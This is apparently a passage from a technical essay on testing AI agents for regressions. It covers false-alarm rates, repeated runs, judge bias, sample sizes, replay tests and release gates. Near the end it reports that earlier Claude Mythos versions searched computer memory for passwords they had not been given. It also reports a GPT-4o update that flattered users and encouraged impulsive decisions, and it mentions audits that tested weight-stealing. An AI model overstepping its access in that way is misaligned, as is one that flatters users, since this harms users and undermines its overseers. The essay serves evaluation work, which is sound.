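Suppose each scenario fails in 1% of runs even when the change is harmless, because the agent's behaviour varies or the judge makes a mistake. The probability that all 50 scenarios pass is then 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, so 39.5% of harmless changes raise at least one false alarm.

Developers can't avoid this by turning the model's randomness setting down to zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, and some variation remained at the zero setting.

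Now suppose that 2% of changes do harm, and that each harmful change makes one scenario fail in 60% of runs. Out of 1,000 changes:

- 20 are harmful, and the affected scenario fails for 12 of them.
- 3 of the other 8 harmful changes raise an alarm by chance, from an unrelated scenario.
- 980 are harmless, and 387 of them raise an alarm (980 × 0.395).

Developers see alarms on 402 changes, but only 12 (3%) come from the affected scenario. The other 97% are false, whereas Google's limit for review comments is 10%. A team making 20 changes a day would investigate eight alarms daily and find a real fault about once every four days. Its developers would probably soon start rerunning the suite until it passed, giving each harmful change another chance to get through.

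### Three failures in five runs

The team could instead run each scenario five times and raise an alarm only if it fails at least three times. There are ten ways to pick three runs out of five, so a scenario unaffected by the change fails exactly three times with a probability of

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001.

Four or five chance failures are so rare that they add almost nothing. With 50 scenarios, about 0.05% of harmless changes raise an alarm.

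For a harmful change, the affected scenario fails three, four or five times with a probability of

(10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²) + (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The detection rate therefore rises from 60% to 68%. Out of 1,000 changes, developers see about 13.7 true alarms and 0.5 false ones, so about 97% of alarms are true. The test now needs 250 runs per change instead of 50.

Once a scenario has passed three of its five runs, it can no longer fail three, so the team can skip the rest. This gives the same verdicts with about 152 runs on a harmless change. Running every scenario once and repeating only those that fail would take fewer runs, but it misses more faults.

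| Rule for an alarm | Runs on a typical harmless change | Harmless changes that raise an alarm | Harmful changes caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure in one run | 50 | 39.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Two failures in five runs | 250 | 4.8% | 91% | 28% |
| Three failures in five runs | 250, or 152 with early stopping | 0.05% | 68% | 97% |
| One failure, then at least two more in four repeats | 52 | 0.03% | 49% | 97% |

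These results depend heavily on the 1% assumption. If scenarios failed by chance in 5% of runs, only about 20% of the alarms under the three-in-five rule would be true. Before using any such rule, a team should run the suite many times on an unchanged agent to measure how often each scenario fails.

In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) examined three common tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, and found that none could combine repeated runs of the same input into one verdict. They argue that the rule for combining runs should depend on the requirement. A strict requirement should pass only if no run breaks it, while a softer one, such as politeness, could pass if most runs meet it.

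By that standard, the three-in-five rule is too lenient for the payroll scenario, since an agent that leaked the file in two runs out of five would pass. If the log shows that the file left the company, the failure can't be a judging error, and even one such run is a real fault. But if the previous version leaks the file just as often, blocking the new change won't fix the problem. The team could report every confirmed leak to whoever is responsible for the agent, and use the three-in-five rule only to decide whether to block a change.

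### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a scenario helps with errors that vary from run to run, but not with a mistake the judge makes every time. Suppose a developer edits the prompt so that the agent ends its messages with "Shared with your team", and the judge treats this as evidence that the agent sent the file to people who shouldn't have it. The scenario will fail in all five runs, although the change is harmless. The opposite mistake, such as accepting an agent's false claim that it asked for permission, is more dangerous because the scenario will pass every time.

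Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models by showing them pairs of answers, each in both orders, and asking which answer was better. Two of the judges were almost perfectly consistent when they repeated the same comparisons, yet strongly favoured answers in one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two, chose its favoured position about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

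*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge needed an average of 11 repeated verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching its verdict over 50 trials. The 50-trial verdict is only the verdict it tends to reach, which may still be wrong.

The team therefore has to compare the judge with people, and the simplest measure, how often they agree, is misleading when failures are rare. If 99% of transcripts are harmless, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 99% of the time and never catch a fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

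kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and agreement expected by chance are both 0.99, so kappa is 0. On one widely used benchmark, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. To get enough failures for a useful comparison, the team could deliberately break the agent, for instance by deleting its instruction to ask before sending files, and have people label the resulting transcripts.

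### The cost of detecting a smaller rise

A change that makes a scenario fail in 60% of runs is fairly easy to detect. But if a change raises a scenario's failure rate from 5% to 15%, the three-in-five rule would flag that scenario less than 3% of the time.

To detect such a rise reliably, the team has to compare failure rates over many runs of the old and new versions. It first has to choose a significance level and a power. At 5% significance, the comparison wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. At 80% power, it detects a real rise of this size 80% of the time. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of runs per version:

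(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 137.

A slightly more exact formula gives 141, so the team needs about 140 runs per version. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a smaller difference takes many more runs. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, for example, takes about 430.

These figures are for a single scenario. Testing all 50 separately would take 7,000 runs per version, and the false alarms would return, because with a 5% chance of a false difference in each scenario, 92% of harmless changes would show at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Pooling the results needs fewer runs, since three per scenario give 150 in total, but it works only if the failure rate rises across most of the suite. If just one scenario's rate rises from 5% to 15%, the pooled rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

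Researchers who measured the variation in their own experiments found a similar range for the number of runs needed. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting the effect of a model upgrade on coding agents took about 21 runs of each version, while telling different agents apart took roughly 39 to 113. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for improving agents automatically, detecting a gap of 6.6 points required two to six independent runs per method, and detecting a gap of 1.2 points required 33 to 181.

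A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the team knows from long experience that the old failure rate is 5%, and wants to know whether the new rate is 5% or 15%. A failure is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 15% by 3. Each pass multiplies them by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89. The odds start at 1, and the team stops when they reach 16, which raises an alarm, or fall to 0.21, which passes the change. These limits correspond to the same 5% and 80% as before. Three failures in a row at the start would raise an alarm, and 15 passes in a row would pass the change. An unchanged agent would need roughly 30 runs on average.

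Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, reports that stopping early cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with three kinds of agent, though this is one developer's result for their own tool. The tool also has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to justify a pass or a fail.

### Which checks to run when

The price per run largely determines where each check can go. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios, or 5,000 runs, would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent on a leading model. The experiments in the same report cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the 5,000 runs would cost $150. The table below uses both 3 cents and $5 per run. Its last row assumes that results for the old version are already on record.

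| When | Check | Model runs | Cost at 3 cents | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During code review | Replays of past failures, with recorded model replies | 0 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| During code review | Each scenario once, with four repeats after a failure | About 52 | $1.60 | $260 |
| Every night | Each scenario five times, with an alarm after three failures | Up to 250 | $7.50 | $1,250 |
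| Before a release or a new model | The ten most dangerous scenarios, 140 times each | 1,400 | $42 | $7,000 |

The review check can finish in about twice the time of the slowest scenario, because the first 50 runs can take place at the same time, followed by all the repeats together. At $5 per run, a team making 20 changes a day would spend over $5,000 daily on this check. The team would probably keep only the replays in code review and leave the live runs until night.

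A harmful change that gets through review stays in the agent, so the nightly check has another chance to catch it every night, which the figures for a single change don't include. With a 68% chance each night, the probability of catching it by the third night is about 97%.

Developers at Facebook ignored Infer's nightly list, however, so the team should send the alarm to whoever made the change that caused it. If there were 20 changes that day, the team can find that change in at most five steps by halving the range each time, as OSS-Fuzz does. At each step, it would run the failing scenario ten times and count at least two failures as a fault. This would give the wrong answer less than once in 200 steps, and the whole search would take about 50 runs.

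Before a release, the team has time to run the larger samples, and to have people read transcripts and try attacks that no scenario covers yet.

### Telling new failures from old ones

A developer who gets an alarm will want to know whether their change caused it. The simplest way to find out is to run the failing scenario on the previous version as well. If the old version fails about as often, the team adds the failure to a list of known problems and doesn't hold up the change. This takes only a few extra runs, because the team does it only after an alarm.

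The team also needs to recognise a failure when it recurs. It could record the scenario, the rule the agent broke, the tool it used and the type of recipient. For example, "payroll scenario, file left the company, sent by email, outside address" would identify one failure, however the agent worded its messages. A hash of the text, like Infer's, won't work because transcripts vary too much.

### Replaying a failure

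If the agent does send a file to too many people, the team will want to turn the incident into a permanent test, but the model may do something else when the agent runs again. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes tests that avoid this with fixed model replies and can switch back to the real model partway through. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, fixed replies took the conversation through a vehicle check. The driver then asked for winter tyres, and the test used the trace (the record of the agent's steps) to check whether the agent had booked the right appointment.

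Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, take the replies from a recorded incident instead of writing them by hand. One of their examples is an agent that sends an email to too broad an audience. The same method would work for the office agent:

1. While the agent is in use, the tool records the input and output of every model call and tool call.
2. After the incident, a developer adds a check to the sending tool that refuses any recipient who isn't on an approved list.
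3. The test replays the model's recorded request to send the file, but runs the new code of the sending tool.
4. The test passes if the tool refuses the request.

If the test also replays the sending tool's recorded output, the new check never runs, and the test shows the same unsafe result whether or not the developer has fixed the fault. Chawla and Koul planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools from six incidents. Tests that ran the tools' new code detected 51 of them, while tests that replayed everything detected none. Most of the other 141 faults made no difference for the recorded input, and none let the unsafe action through.

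A full set of these replays took 3.6 milliseconds and needed no calls to a real model, so a team could run it on every change. But the six incidents were small simulations that Chawla and Koul built themselves, with stand-ins for the models. A real sending tool would have to run in a sandbox during the test, or a faulty check could let it send the file again.

More fundamentally, replay can't show how the model would respond to an edited prompt, because the recorded reply comes from a model that read the old one. Replay tests the scaffold, but only live runs can test the model's decision. The team can still save money by replaying everything up to the bad decision and running the model live from there.

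### Finding the component at fault

The trace can also help with the problem that Van der Maden and colleagues found in product teams, which often couldn't tell what had caused a bad result. In the scenario with two Sams, the agent might send the contract to the wrong one for at least three reasons:

| What the trace shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The address book search returned only the outside Sam | The search tool |
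| The search returned both, and the model chose one without asking | The model or the prompt |
| The model asked the user, but the file went out before the answer | The scaffold |

A test can check each of an agent's steps separately and report the first one that went wrong. Engineers at BMW and Amazon did something similar with an agent that investigates faults in cloud services. They checked that it looked up the system's architecture before reading the error logs, because different services produce similar errors and the agent could otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

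The trace doesn't separate the effects of the model and the prompt. If a developer changed both, the team would have to run the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt.

### Keeping the scenarios current

A scenario can become useless without ever failing, much as a fuzz harness can keep running while it tests less and less of a program. A new model might recognise the payroll email as a test, or spot the trick so easily that passing is no longer evidence of how it handles subtler attacks. The rate of chance failures may also change, which would change the number of false alarms.

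When the team replaces the model, it should therefore run the full suite on both models and measure again how often scenarios fail by chance. It could also run the suite on a deliberately broken agent, such as one without the instruction to ask before sending files. If that agent still passes the two-Sams scenario, the scenario may need rewriting.

Recordings also go out of date as the agent changes. Chawla and Koul's tool stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer of the replayed calls than it did in the recording, so developers know to record the incident again. It doesn't detect when the agent makes the same calls in a different order.

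### Running part of a benchmark

Running only some of the tests also saves money. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied this on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used the results of 574 past runs, the first half to choose questions and the second half to test how well a partial run predicted the full score.

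Some of their methods rely on item response theory, which comes from school and university exams. It gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker (here, a version of the agent) an ability, and estimates both from past results. In the simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). The agent has a 50% chance of passing if its ability equals the difficulty, 88% if its ability is two units higher, and 12% if it is two units lower. A question the agent is almost certain to pass or fail adds little information about its ability, so an adaptive test picks the question whose outcome is least certain, updates its estimate of the agent's ability, and picks again. At the end, it predicts the results of the questions it didn't ask. A more elaborate form gives each version of the agent several abilities, since one version might be better at finding data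 and another at analysing it.

The table shows the average error in the predicted score, in percentage points:

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Random choice | 2.94 | 1.79 |

With 200 questions (38.5% of a full run), the best adaptive method was off by an average of 1.03 points. Yet the team deployed the fixed sets because they were simpler to operate. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, while a fixed set can run all at once. A fixed set's cost is also known in advance, and developers can compare results on the same questions from one version to the next. The team apparently decided that these advantages outweighed the extra error of 0.37 points, much as Coverity gave up better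 analyses to keep its results stable.

The fixed sets also needed little upkeep during the study. A set of 200 questions chosen from 14 runs on a single day did about as well as one chosen from four weeks of runs. The original set also worked on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points. She and Lin still recommend choosing the questions again after a major change to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full benchmark occasionally.

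This approach suits a quality score much better than a safety gate. If one of the 519 questions starts to fail, the full score drops by only 0.2 points, far less than the average error of any of these methods. A fixed set of 200 would also leave out 319 questions, and for the office agent, one of those might be the payroll leak scenario. She and Lin acknowledge that they did not test how often partial runs would miss a regression or cause a false alarm at a gate.

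### Behavioural tests that can stop a change

Few companies have described a behavioural test that works as a gate, and the accounts below give no figures for false alarms. The closest to the design above is a pipeline from BMW and Amazon that runs on every new release of an agent, even if only the prompt or the model has changed. It tests single components first, then how they work together, and finally the whole agent. A failed check stops the release. Most of the examples test whether the agent chose the right tool rather than whether it resisted an attack.

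In 2026, Anthropic introduced a testing period before internal use with Claude Mythos Preview. It kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of test. These included an automated audit, attempts to get the model to steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real requests from employees to coding agents. The team found no sign of consistently misaligned goals, and research leaders reviewed its findings before lifting the block.

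The gate missed the most concerning behaviour, which employees discovered only when they used the model. Earlier versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords they had not been given. Anthropic attributes the miss to the short window, the difficulty of simulating very long sessions, and the rarity of the behaviour. A behaviour that occurred in one session out of 10,000 would have only about a 21% chance of appearing in Anthropic's standard audit of 2,300 sessions. Anthropic still considers the gate worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

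Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 even though it reported that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. The company appears to weigh audit scores along with other evidence instead of applying a fixed limit.

A gate also can't stop a fault it doesn't test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions passed the company's checks. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination served mainly to track progress, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the other results looked good, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after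 the rollout finished, and has since promised to let such behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement.
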